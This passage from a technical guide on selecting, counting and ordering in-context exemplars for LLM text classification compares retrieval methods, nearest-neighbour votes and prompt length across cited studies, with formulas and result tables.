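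Other retrievers are trained on how well the language model performs with different examples, as Rubin, Herzig and Berant's was. They take longer to build, and their results are uneven. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three trained selectors, UPRISE, Se² and SeDPO, with BM25 on five classification tasks. With LLaMA3-8B, BM25 averaged 74.8% and the trained selectors 71.5% to 73.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, BM25 averaged 80.5% and the trained selectors 78.4% to 80.3%. Training took 13 to 157 minutes per dataset on average, while BM25 needs no training.

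UPRISE did beat BM25 on news topics by about five points with both models, so a trained selector can be worthwhile for a particular task. The comparison used only two to six exemplars per prompt, and it included the three selectors as baselines for the researchers' own method.

Training a selector can be much simpler. *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) trains a logistic regression model on pairs of labelled texts to predict whether they share a label, based on their word overlap and the ratio of their lengths. The texts most likely to share the query text's label become exemplars.

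The reasoning behind this assumes that a single exemplar with the right label is enough for a correct answer. If exemplar i has the right label with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then

P(correct) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.79. Choosing the exemplars with the highest probabilities maximizes the result.

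The assumption is too optimistic. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the right label was among the exemplars for 97.0% of BFRS test reports, yet Mistral-7B's weighted F1 was only 0.774. Wang and Jia's selector still consistently ranked near the top of 12 methods across four intent datasets and five models. Selecting by similarity alone was a strong baseline, and no method was best in every setting. Better selection helped small models most and could hurt larger ones when the labels were very fine-grained.

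### Adding a second criterion to similarity

Two reviews can resemble each other even though one is clearly positive and the other is mixed. Jiang and colleagues' method, TopK+L2D, looks for exemplars that match the query text in this respect too. They first fine-tune a small classifier, RoBERTa, on the task's training data. For each query text, an encoder retrieves the 30 nearest candidates, and RoBERTa estimates how probable each label is for the query text and for every candidate. The method then scores each candidate e for the query text x:

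score(x, e) = α · sim(x, e) + (1 − α) · (1 − JS(pₓ, pₑ))

Here sim is cosine similarity, and pₓ and pₑ are the two sets of label probabilities. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. It compares each set with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p(c) log₂(p(c)/m(c)) + ½ Σ q(c) log₂(q(c)/m(c))

The sums run over the labels c. The researchers set α to 0.5, giving both criteria equal weight, and put the eight highest-scoring candidates in the prompt.

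Suppose RoBERTa gives a mixed review a 60% chance of being positive. One candidate has a similarity of 0.90 and a 98% chance of being positive, so its divergence is 0.185 and its score is 0.86. Another has a similarity of 0.80 and a 55% chance of being positive, so its divergence is 0.002 and its score is 0.90. The method ranks the second candidate higher because it is also a mixed review.

Across the seven tasks, this raised average accuracy from 81.55% with similarity alone to 83.96%. The largest gains were 4.07 points on SST-5 and 3.47 on MNLI. On customer reviews, the gain was 1.06 points, which is four more of the 376 test texts classified correctly.

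This method requires a fine-tuned classifier, which could classify the text by itself. On four of the tasks, RoBERTa alone averaged 84.0%. With exemplars chosen using RoBERTa, two small language models, Gemma2-2B and Phi3-mini, averaged 79.3% and 79.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 85.2%. If the language model is weak, it would therefore be simpler and more accurate to use RoBERTa's answer.

Another criterion, ConE, favours exemplars that make the query text itself easier for the language model to predict. It requires running the model for every candidate. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 81.85%, only 0.30 points above similarity alone.

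Kweon and colleagues' TopicK does this kind of work in advance. GPT-4o tags every pool text with topics, and a small network learns to predict those topics from embeddings. The language model also classifies the whole pool without exemplars, to find the topics on which it makes mistakes. For each query text, TopicK then picks exemplars one at a time, favouring those that cover topics that are relevant to the query, on which the model performs poorly, and that earlier exemplars have not covered.

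With Llama-3.1-8B, using TopicK instead of similarity alone raised accuracy from 66.25% to 68.06% on MNLI and from 77.95% to 81.35% on QNLI. Using a larger model made much more difference. With similarity alone, moving from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 8-billion one added 15.7 points on MNLI and 17.8 on QNLI.

A second model can also estimate usefulness directly. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, retrieve the 20 texts nearest to the query and ask a decision model whether each would help to classify it. The decision model gives probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text, and they put the candidates with the highest probability of "yes" into the prompt. With eight exemplars, this raised average accuracy on five tasks by 3.3 points for Llama3.2-1B and by 4.5 or 6.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, depending on the decision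 model.

These gains required 20 extra model runs per query text, and the decision models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, were larger than the models that classified the texts. A user who can run a decision model should first check how well it classifies the texts by itself. To reduce the computation, Song and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate the decision model's scores.

### Predicting whether a set will work

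The methods above mostly score candidates one by one, but a prompt contains a whole set. Wang and colleagues therefore predict whether a set of exemplars will lead to the right answer. They first run the language model on each training text with many random sets, each containing one exemplar per label, and record which sets lead to the right answer. They then train small models to predict this result from the text and the set.

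For a new query text, the system draws random sets of exemplars until one passes a threshold, and only then runs the language model. If a fifth of random sets would work, ten draws have an 89% chance of including at least one good set, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. If only 2% would work, the chance is 18%. The system therefore estimates each query text's difficulty and draws more sets for harder ones, but it skips the search when success looks very unlikely.

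This method averaged 77.6% with LLaMA3-8B and 82.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, 2.8 and 2.4 points above BM25. Training took less than seven minutes per dataset on average. However, the predictions apply to one language model and one way of drawing exemplars, so changing the model, the pool or the prompt format usually requires collecting new results.

### Where the choice makes a difference

Wang and colleagues also measured how many texts depend on the choice of exemplars, by trying 1,000 random sets on each test text. With LLaMA3-8B, almost any set gave the right answer for 94.0% of the SST-2 reviews, and almost no set did for another 5.3%. The choice mattered much for the remaining 0.7%. That share was 28.1% on TREC, where the task is to sort questions into six types, and 17.9% on SST-5. Almost no random set gave the right answer for a further 38.4% of the SST-5 reviews, though exemplars similar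 to the review might help with some of those.

Choosing exemplars by similarity also requires that similar texts tend to have the same label. Milios and colleagues tested this by replacing the retrieved exemplars with random texts that had the same labels. Accuracy fell on HWU64, where people tend to phrase the same intent in similar ways, but hardly changed on GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled with more than 25 emotions.

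GoEmotions also has a "neutral" label, which retrieval handles badly. "Neutral" was among the three most common retrieved labels for only 9% of the 1,605 neutral comments in the test set. A neutral comment about a football match resembles other comments about football, whatever emotion they express. Any label that means "none of the above" is likely to have the same problem.

Retrieval helps most when there are many labels, only a few exemplars fit in the prompt, and similar texts usually share a label. It adds little when the model already does well without it, as on SST-2, or when similar texts often have different labels.

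A more elaborate selector can produce real gains of two or three points. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their comparison with ten random seeds, TopK+L2D was reliably better than ConE. But many other differences are larger. With the same BM25 exemplars, for example, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 5.7 points more than LLaMA3-8B in Wang and colleagues' tests. For most projects, it makes sense to start with embedding search over the whole pool and try a stronger language model before building a special selector.

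## Checking the model against a plain nearest-neighbour vote

Suppose a retriever finds eight texts similar to a customer's message, and seven of them are labelled card_arrival. A plain nearest-neighbour vote would answer card_arrival from the labels alone. A language model that gives the same answer may have used the content of the texts, or it may have repeated the most common label in its prompt, and its accuracy is the same either way. Comparing the model's accuracy with the vote's separates the model's contribution from the retriever's. The vote takes almost no extra work, because the retriever has already found the examples.

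Researchers often leave this comparison out. *TaskVICL* (2026), which studies retrieval for models that take images as well as text, reports that recent papers on choosing exemplars for such models do not include a vote. Yet *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models of this kind did no better with retrieved exemplars than a majority vote over the same exemplars.

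### The recovered share

Let Z be the model's score without exemplars, M its score with them, and V the score of a vote over the same exemplars. The recovered share is the part of the model's gain that the vote achieves by itself:

recovered share = (V − Z) / (M − Z)

A share of 0 means that the vote does no better than the model without exemplars, and a share of 1 means that it matches the model with them. On the Manifesto test set, Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the category definitions and measured weighted F1. The vote's share is (0.515 − 0.404) / (0.551 − 0.404) = 0.111 / 0.147 ≈ 0.76. On BFRS, it is (0.760 − 0.548) / (0.774 − 0.548) = 0.212 / 0.226 ≈ 0.94. Using unrounded scores, they report 75% and 93%, and conclude that the neighbours' labels explain most of the gain from retrieval on these two datasets.

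They give the share only for Mistral-7B. Their scores for Llama-3.3-70B lead to much lower figures.

| Dataset, model | Without exemplars | Vote | With exemplars | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, Mistral-7B | 0.404 | 0.515 | 0.551 | 75% |
| Manifesto, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.570 | 35% |
| BFRS, Mistral-7B | 0.548 | 0.760 | 0.774 | 93% |
| BFRS, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.704 | 0.760 | 0.806 | 55% |

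The vote uses neither model, so its score is the same for both. Llama starts closer to the vote's score and finishes further above it. A high recovered share can therefore reflect a weak language model as much as a good retriever, and a share measured with one model doesn't apply to another.

The ratio is also misleading when exemplars add little. On CCC, exemplars lowered Llama's score from 0.652 to 0.639, and the vote scored 0.649. The formula gives 23%, although there was no gain to recover. Mishra and colleagues leave CCC out because its gain is small and changes with the prompt. Reporting all three scores, with a confidence interval for the difference between the model and the vote, is safer. For Mistral-7B that difference was 0.037 on Manifesto and 0.015 on BFRS, and both 95% intervals lie above zero.

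The choice of score also affects the size of the gap. On BFRS, Llama beat the vote by 0.046 in weighted F1 but by 0.088 in macro F1, so the vote did worse on rare labels than its weighted score suggests.

### Where the neighbours disagree

The language model's advantage comes mostly from query texts whose neighbours have competing labels. Mishra and colleagues compared the two methods on the development texts whose exemplars all had the same label, and on the quarter of texts where the two leading labels were closest in total similarity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

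| Dataset | Neighbours | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | Unanimous | 83.1 | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Manifesto | Closest contest | 47.6 | 49.2 | 28.9 |
| BFRS | Unanimous | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
| BFRS | Closest contest | 58.4 | 63.4 | 49.3 |
| CCC | Unanimous | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| CCC | Closest contest | 66.7 | 59.5 | 52.4 |

When the neighbours all have the same label, the vote equals or beats both models. On Manifesto it beats Mistral-7B by more than ten points, so Mistral-7B must sometimes have predicted a different label when the neighbours' label was correct. When the vote is close, both models beat it on every dataset. Mishra and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, so the small ones may be noise.

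Close contests between labels are hard for a vote, as the query text in the Plaid Cymru prompt shows: "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." The correct label is MARKET_REGULATION, which only the fourth of the eight exemplars has. EQUALITY_POSITIVE and CIVIC_MINDEDNESS_POSITIVE appear twice each, and EQUALITY_POSITIVE wins the vote on total similarity. A model that read the exemplars could still pick the fourth as the best match, but Mistral-7B chose the label of the nearest one and was also wrong. A model can also use the definitions to name the right label when no exemplar has it, which a vote cannot do.

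Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, found a similar pattern in tabular data, where each item is a row of attributes, such as those of a car or a patient. They gave four models and a distance-weighted vote the same eight neighbours for each item, across 19 datasets. The vote had the highest average accuracy, 85.50%, and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.26%.

When the most common label covered only four of the eight neighbours, three of the four models beat the vote, Gemma3-27B by 3.60 points. When it covered five to seven, all four models did worse than the vote, and Qwen3-8B was 9.91 points behind at five. When all eight neighbours had the same label, the differences were close to zero.

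They also split the disagreements into beneficial overrides, where the model is right and the vote is wrong, and harmful overrides, where the vote is right and the model is wrong. The model's accuracy minus the vote's equals the rate of beneficial overrides minus the rate of harmful ones. On a diabetes dataset, for example, Gemma3-12B corrected the vote on 11.17% of rows and replaced a correct vote with a wrong answer on 21.56%, so its accuracy was 10.39 points lower than the vote's. When the model and the vote are equally accurate, the split shows whether the model is repeating the vote's answers or adding as many errors as it corrects.

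### Six text datasets

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) make the broadest comparison on text. For each query text, they retrieved the nearest training texts by embedding and used these exemplars to classify the query with three language models, a nearest-neighbour vote, and logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each input feature. They trained a new logistic regression for each query, using only its exemplars. The table shows accuracy with ten exemplars.

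| Dataset | Vote | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| News Category (ten news sections) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine author) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
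| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SemEval-2019 (posts with four sentiment labels) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The language models score at most one point higher than the vote on AG News, about 20 points higher on SST-2, and 13 to 24 points higher on SemEval-2019. The gap is probably smaller on AG News because similar news reports usually share a topic, while two reviews of the same film can have opposite sentiments. When the number of exemplars was raised to 30, the vote still scored 0.73 on SST-2 and 0.47 on SemEval-2019.

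Milios and colleagues found an even larger gap on GoEmotions. With ten texts per label in the pool, copying the label of the single nearest text gave a macro F1 of 11.0 out of 100, compared with 37.8 for LLaMA 2 70B. On BANKING77, where similar wording is a better guide to the label, this method gave 85.39% accuracy, about five points below LLaMA 2 70B with 20 examples.

Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar predictions, so Narnoli and Surdeanu also measured how often the classifiers agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement pₒ for the agreement pₑ that chance would produce:

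κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for identical predictions and 0 for chance agreement. Between GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour vote, it was 0.87 on AG News but only 0.09 on AuTexTification, although their accuracies on AuTexTification were a percentage point apart. The two methods misclassify different texts in that dataset, and neither does much better than guessing.

### Does the model fall back on what it already knows?

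Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute these results to how relevant the exemplars are to the query text. They argue that the model behaves much like a vote when the exemplars are relevant, but that when they are not, the vote becomes less accurate while the model can still use knowledge from pretraining. Film reviews fit this explanation well, since a model hardly needs examples to recognise praise.

An annotator marked which exemplars were relevant for 50 query texts from each dataset. With 20 exemplars, the correlation between a dataset's average relevance and the agreement (kappa) between GPT-4o-mini and the vote was 0.795. Because there are only six datasets, this falls just short of significance at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.81. The correlation could also arise if the model ignored the exemplars, because relevant exemplars make the vote more accurate, and a more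 accurate vote agrees more often with any model that is usually right.

In a second, more direct test, Narnoli and Surdeanu ran each model on 50 texts per dataset, once without exemplars and once with ten poor ones. If a model falls back on prior knowledge when the exemplars are poor, its two sets of answers should match. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement between the two sets, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on AG News and 0.98 on News Category, but 0.13 on SemEval-2019. For the other two models, kappa was below 0.10 on AuTexTification. Narnoli and Surdeanu describe the vast majority of the values as substantial or better, but only seven of the 18 exceed 0.60, the usual threshold for "substantial". Poor exemplars therefore change the models' answers in some cases but have little effect in others.

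A model also needs relevant knowledge to fall back on. In the tabular experiments, all four models did 1.6 to 9.8 points worse than the vote when the neighbours disagreed and were also unusually far from the query. A model probably learns less from pretraining about rows of measurements than about film reviews. Narnoli and Surdeanu expect the model to hold up only on tasks that its pretraining covered well, which is consistent with these results.

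### A vote or a trained classifier?

The study also bears on a debate over whether in-context learning works like gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that normally happens in training. Some researchers have shown that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can carry out a form of gradient descent while it reads its prompt. Others have found that in-context learning and gradient descent behave differently in practice. Narnoli and Surdeanu use logistic regression to represent gradient descent and conclude that in-context learning is closer to the nearest-neighbour vote.

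With ten exemplars, GPT-4o-mini agrees only slightly more with the nearest-neighbour vote (average kappa 0.49 on the 50-text samples) than with logistic regression (0.48), and logistic regression is closer on two of the six datasets. The logistic regression also used word counts from ten short texts, not embeddings. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier might resemble the models more closely. In any case, agreement between outputs cannot show how a model reached them.

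### Choosing between the vote and the model

A project can test whether the language model improves on the vote with a few hundred labelled texts that are not in the pool. It should score the vote, the model with retrieved examples and the model without them on the same texts, using the measure that matters for the project. It should also choose the number of neighbours for the vote separately, because the best number for the language model may be different.

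The vote is the better choice when it comes within the margin of error of the model with exemplars, as on AG News. It is fast and far cheaper, and anyone can inspect the neighbours behind a decision. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) ran 37 language tasks, eight of them classification. The whole set cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.14 with the embedding model that did best at classification. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, that model averaged 90.8% on the classification tasks, against 85.2% for Gemini. Only the nearest-neighbour classifier had labelled texts to work from, so the result shows the benefit of having a labelled pool but not how well Gemini would have done with the same texts.

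The model with exemplars is worth its cost when it clearly beats both alternatives, as Llama did on Manifesto and BFRS. This is most likely when neighbours often disagree and the model is strong. Exemplars make every prompt longer. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), they raised GPT-4o's average input on one dataset from 181 to 757 tokens.

The model without exemplars is the natural choice when there is no labelled pool or when exemplars don't raise the score. It can also be best for rare labels. In Mishra and colleagues' tests on CCC, Llama's macro F1 was 0.480 with definitions alone and 0.411 with exemplars added, while the nearest-neighbour vote scored 0.381.

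A project can also combine the two methods by accepting the vote when the neighbours are unanimous and calling the model otherwise. On AG News, all ten exemplars had the same label for 49% of the test texts, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the vote on 99.4% of those. The rule would save about half the model calls and change roughly 0.3% of the predictions. On SST-2, the same rule would probably do harm, because GPT-4o-mini rejected the unanimous label for about one text in eight and is much more accurate than the vote. Unanimous neighbours can all be wrong, so before a project stops calling the model for these texts, it should count how often the model corrects the vote and how often it replaces a correct label with a wrong one.

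When none of the three scores is good enough, the vote can help show whether to work on the retriever first. In *TaskVICL*, better retrieval raised the vote's accuracy by an average of 22 points on five image datasets. Giving the same neighbours to the model added another 2.3 points. On all five datasets, the vote with the better neighbours was more accurate than the model with the worse ones.

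## How many exemplars to use and in what order

A retriever ranks the whole pool, and the prompt's designer must decide how many of the top exemplars to include. Researchers have used anything from one exemplar to more than 2,000. The right number depends mainly on the number of labels, the model, and whether the exemplars are retrieved or drawn at random. Their order also affects the result, mostly in short prompts.

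### What another exemplar adds

An extra exemplar may show a label that the prompt did not yet contain. If a user draws k exemplars at random from a pool with L equally common labels, the chance that a given label appears at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/L)ᵏ

With two equally common labels, eight randomly chosen exemplars have a 99.6% chance of including at least one with the right label. With 13 labels, 32 exemplars have a 92% chance, but with the 77 labels of BANKING77, they have only a 34% chance. A retriever needs far fewer exemplars because it selects texts that are likely to have the right label.

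Adding exemplars can help even after each label is likely to be covered. In the 13-class task on illicit promotion, Wu and colleagues drew up to 128 exemplars at random. F1 was still rising at 128, although each label already had a 99% chance of appearing by 64. The later exemplars must have helped in another way, perhaps by showing the boundaries between categories, or because a larger draw is more likely to include a text that resembles the query.

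Adding exemplars lengthens the prompt by an amount that depends on the texts. Eight Manifesto sentences of typical length add about 140 words, while ten of the protest articles in CCC add more than 4,000. Each additional text from a retriever is also less similar to the query text than the one before, so the prompt contains more irrelevant material.

Some models are better than others at using a relevant exemplar among many irrelevant ones. Wu and colleagues hid an exact copy of the query text, with its correct label, among up to 127 random exemplars. Mistral, Llama and Phi-3-small stayed close to 100% accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy in the longest prompts.

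### Drawing the curve

To choose the number of exemplars, k, a user can run the classifier on the same development texts with several values, such as 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and plot the score against k. The values should include 0 because exemplars sometimes lower the score. If the exemplars are chosen at random, each point should be an average over several draws. The user then fixes k and runs the classifier on the test set once.

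Mishra and colleagues chose the number of exemplars that scored highest on the development set, which was 8 for Manifesto, 10 for CCC and 20 for BFRS. The table shows the weighted F1 each number would have given on the test sets for Mistral-7B with retrieved exemplars and category definitions.

| Dataset | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.540 | 0.542 | 0.546 |
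| BFRS | 0.548 | 0.744 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.767 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| CCC | 0.658 | 0.672 | 0.679 | 0.649 | 0.687 | 0.677 | 0.685 | 0.691 |

On Manifesto, the first three exemplars bring nearly all of the gain. Scores on BFRS improve slowly up to 15 exemplars, and scores on CCC show no clear trend. None of the three chosen numbers of exemplars scored best on the test set, but they fell short of the best by only 0.001 to 0.014. The 95% confidence intervals for single scores are about ±0.03 on Manifesto and CCC and ±0.012 on BFRS, so which number scores highest is partly luck. When several numbers score this closely, the smallest is the sensible choice because it keeps the prompt shortest.

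Performance levels off at a higher number of exemplars when they are chosen at random. In Wu and colleagues' binary task, Mistral, Llama and Qwen improved steadily up to about 32 random exemplars and then levelled off, while two Phi-3 models fluctuated before improving sharply between 16 and 32. False positives can keep falling after overall performance levels off. With retrieved exemplars, Mistral flagged 7.3% of benign texts at 128 exemplars and 5.8% at 200, while its F1 rose by only 0.004.

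Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, found that performance levels off earlier on tabular data. They gave five language models up to 64 random rows from each of 24 two-label datasets. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. GPT-4o-mini's ROC-AUC rose by 0.038 with the first four rows, but by only 0.018 between 8 and 64 rows. GLM-4.7 Flash peaked at 0.748 with 16 rows and fell to 0.723 with 64.

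TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, kept improving on the same datasets, from 0.696 with four rows to 0.845 with 64, so the extra rows held information that the language models did not use. A plateau is a reason to stop adding exemplars to the prompt, but another method may still benefit from more labelled data.

The case for very small sets comes from *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026), which tested five small models, with up to 15 random exemplars, on whether one sentence follows from another or answers a question. The paper concludes that a few representative exemplars often do as well as more. On MNLI, the performance of three of the five models barely changed with the number of exemplars.

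Their detailed results are less uniform. The best setting used 10 or 15 exemplars in seven of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and a single exemplar in four. Llama-3.1-8B did best with one exemplar on all three datasets. Phi-4-mini failed on MNLI with five or fewer exemplars, and with one it gave nearly every text the same label. With 15, it matched the best model. Someone who tested only three exemplars would have wrongly dismissed Phi-4-mini.

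### Hundreds or thousands of exemplars

Newer models have context windows large enough to hold a whole training set. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested this on five datasets with 6 to 151 labels. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further trained for prompts of up to 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 1,000 random exemplars raised its accuracy by 36.8 points on average, and scores kept rising past 2,000 exemplars.

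The advantage of retrieval shrank as prompts grew. On BANKING77, BM25 beat random selection by 51.5 points with one exemplar and by 4.9 points with 1,500. In the longest prompts, random selection scored at most 5 points below retrieval on every dataset.

An experiment on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, suggests why. Bertsch and colleagues let each exemplar attend only to the first block of exemplars and a few nearby blocks, but let the query text attend to all of them. With 50 exemplars per block, accuracy on BANKING77 was still 95% of its normal level, so the model evidently gained little from relating distant exemplars to one another. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that a long prompt helps mainly because the model can pick out relevant exemplars from it, much as a retriever would.

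If so, a retriever with a short prompt should do almost as well. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two versions of Llama 2 with as many exemplars as Bertsch and colleagues put into their prompts. The shorter of the two context windows, 4,000 tokens, holds about 150 BANKING77 messages.

| Dataset (labels) | Random, 4,000 tokens | Random, 80,000 tokens | BM25, 4,000 tokens | BM25, 80,000 tokens |
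|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6) | 80.5 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| TREC-fine (50) | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| NLU (68) | 76.9 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| BANKING77 (77) | 56.4 | 88.0 | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| CLINC150 (151) | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

The short prompt with retrieved exemplars beat the long prompt with random ones on three of the five datasets. Each score comes from only 250 test texts, so gaps of a point or two may be chance, but the 4.4-point gap on BANKING77 is less likely to be. A long prompt with retrieved exemplars gave the best score on every dataset, by less than a point on BANKING77 and by 4.5 points on CLINC150.

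Stronger models seem to need fewer exemplars. On CLINC150, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, among the strongest models when Bertsch and colleagues ran their tests, levelled off with relatively few exemplars. Part of their initial gain came from giving fewer invalid labels.

### When more exemplars lower the score

Bertsch and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy at higher exemplar counts, but other researchers have. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on QNLI, a two-label task, with up to 1,024 exemplars. Its accuracy was 54.1% with 8 exemplars, 78.0% with 256, 76.8% with 512 and 66.7% with 1,024. Without exemplars it scored 20.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. Some of the early gain may therefore come from correctly formatted answers rather than better classification.

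*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* reports that the same model did unusually well on MNLI with four exemplars, but with 128 it scored lowest of all the models. This happened regardless of how the exemplars were selected. Yet in Bertsch and colleagues' tests with random exemplars, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with the longest prompts was never more than 2.2 points below its best. The decline must therefore depend on the task as well as the model. Perhaps long prompts helped in those tests because most of the datasets had dozens of labels, while QNLI has two and MNLI has three.

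Other studies report similar peaks. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) found that too many exemplars made some models worse at classifying software requirements, and that the best number varied by model. In *Delta-KNN* (2025), a study of Alzheimer's disease detection, performance peaked at four exemplars and then fluctuated. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance rose to a peak and then dropped sharply beyond 900 exemplars, even in larger models.

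Prompt length itself may be part of the cause. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), extra material at first improved scores on reasoning problems, but as the prompts grew, scores fell below those of a prompt without exemplars. The study concludes that length alone can cause this drop.

*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared 8 exemplars with 250 or 400 on three reasoning benchmarks. The longer prompts lowered one score from 86.3 to 82.3 and changed the other two by less than a point. They also produced more wrongly formatted answers. The study suggests reserving very long prompts for specialised tasks, since models already handle general ones well. A project with its own codebook therefore has more reason to try them than one that sorts film reviews.

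### Shuffling and grouping

In short prompts, the order of the exemplars can matter a lot. Wu and colleagues repeatedly shuffled each set of exemplars. In the binary task, the standard deviation of Mistral's F1 across orderings was 0.031 with 4 exemplars, 0.048 with 8, 0.015 with 16 and 0.006 with 64. The spread with 8 exemplars is larger than many of the reported gains from better selection methods. With 13 classes, the spread was about 0.018 with 4 to 16 exemplars and fell only to 0.016 with 64.

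In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of exemplars matters as much as the choice of exemplars. For each task, they drew ten random sets and tried each in ten orders. Averaged over all their models and datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.0197 when only the order changed and 0.0225 when only the set changed. On AG News the two were almost equal, at 0.0273 and 0.0275. However, retrieving similar exemplars instead of drawing them at random can make a much larger difference, as it did on Subj in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

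For a fixed set of exemplars, a user can search for a good order. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on development texts and kept the best. In classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set, and about 250 development texts sufficed, which still means up to 8,000 model calls. The best order may also not work well on other data. When they moved it between two sets of mathematics problems, it did no better than an average order.

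Searching for the best order makes less sense with retrieved exemplars, because the set changes with every query text. The user can instead compare simple rules, such as putting the exemplars nearest to the query first or last. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, shuffling the retrieved exemplars made no significant difference on any dataset.

Longer prompts are less sensitive to shuffling but more sensitive to grouping exemplars by label. Bertsch and colleagues found that a random shuffle changed less than half as many predictions with 1,000 exemplars as with 10. But when they sorted 1,169 CLINC150 exemplars by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. In short prompts, sorting had little effect, since few exemplars shared a label. Wu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they grouped exemplars by label in prompts with 32 or more exemplars, and the model favoured whichever label came last.

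Bertsch and colleagues suggest that exemplars are more useful near texts with other labels, because the model relates exemplars to one another only over short distances. Datasets often come sorted by label, so anyone who pastes one into a long prompt should shuffle it first.

### The cost of fixed and retrieved exemplars

A model's intermediate results for each token in a prompt depend only on that token and the ones before it. If many prompts begin with the same text, software can reuse the stored results for that text, which is called caching. When the exemplars are fixed, everything except the query text can be cached. Retrieved exemplars change from query to query, so the instructions and definitions should come before them to remain cacheable.

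Caching makes a fixed prompt much cheaper than a retrieved one of the same length, but retrieval works well with few exemplars, so it is fairer to compare a long fixed prompt with a short retrieved one. A BANKING77 exemplar averages 27.4 tokens, so 20 retrieved exemplars take 548 tokens and 1,500 fixed ones take 41,100. If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the fixed exemplars cost as much as 4,110 ordinary tokens per query text, 7.5 times as much as the retrieved ones. A fixed set of 200 exemplars would cost the same as the 20 retrieved ones.

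Even with a cache, the model must attend to every stored token for each new query text, and the stored results take up memory. Qwen2.5-7B ran out of memory with 1,024 exemplars on five of Ou and colleagues' seven tasks.

Long prompts also reduce the benefit of other speedups. Grushina and colleagues found that reading the label probabilities directly was about 4.5 times as fast as letting the model write its answer when the prompt had no exemplars, but only 1.4 times as fast with 64, because processing the prompt then took most of the time.

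A fixed set of exemplars is still attractive when a project has no good retriever for its texts or needs the same prompt for every query text. Another option is the "cheat sheet" method, which replaces hundreds of exemplars with a short text distilled from them. On the three reasoning benchmarks, it did better than the long prompts but no better than eight ordinary exemplars.

### Varying the number by query text

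Some texts are easy to classify from one neighbour, while others lie between categories and may need more. Parry, Ganguly and Chandra (2024, *In-Context Learning*) therefore trained a classifier to predict how many exemplars, up to five, each query text needs. They tested it with GPT-J on news topics, toxic comments and film reviews. The table gives macro F1 and, in brackets, the average prompt length in tokens.

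| Exemplars | AG News | Toxic comments | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.902 (125) | 0.551 (195) | 0.870 (61) |
| 3 | 0.899 (252) | 0.625 (335) | 0.914 (121) |
| 5 | 0.892 (380) | 0.622 (431) | 0.923 (181) |
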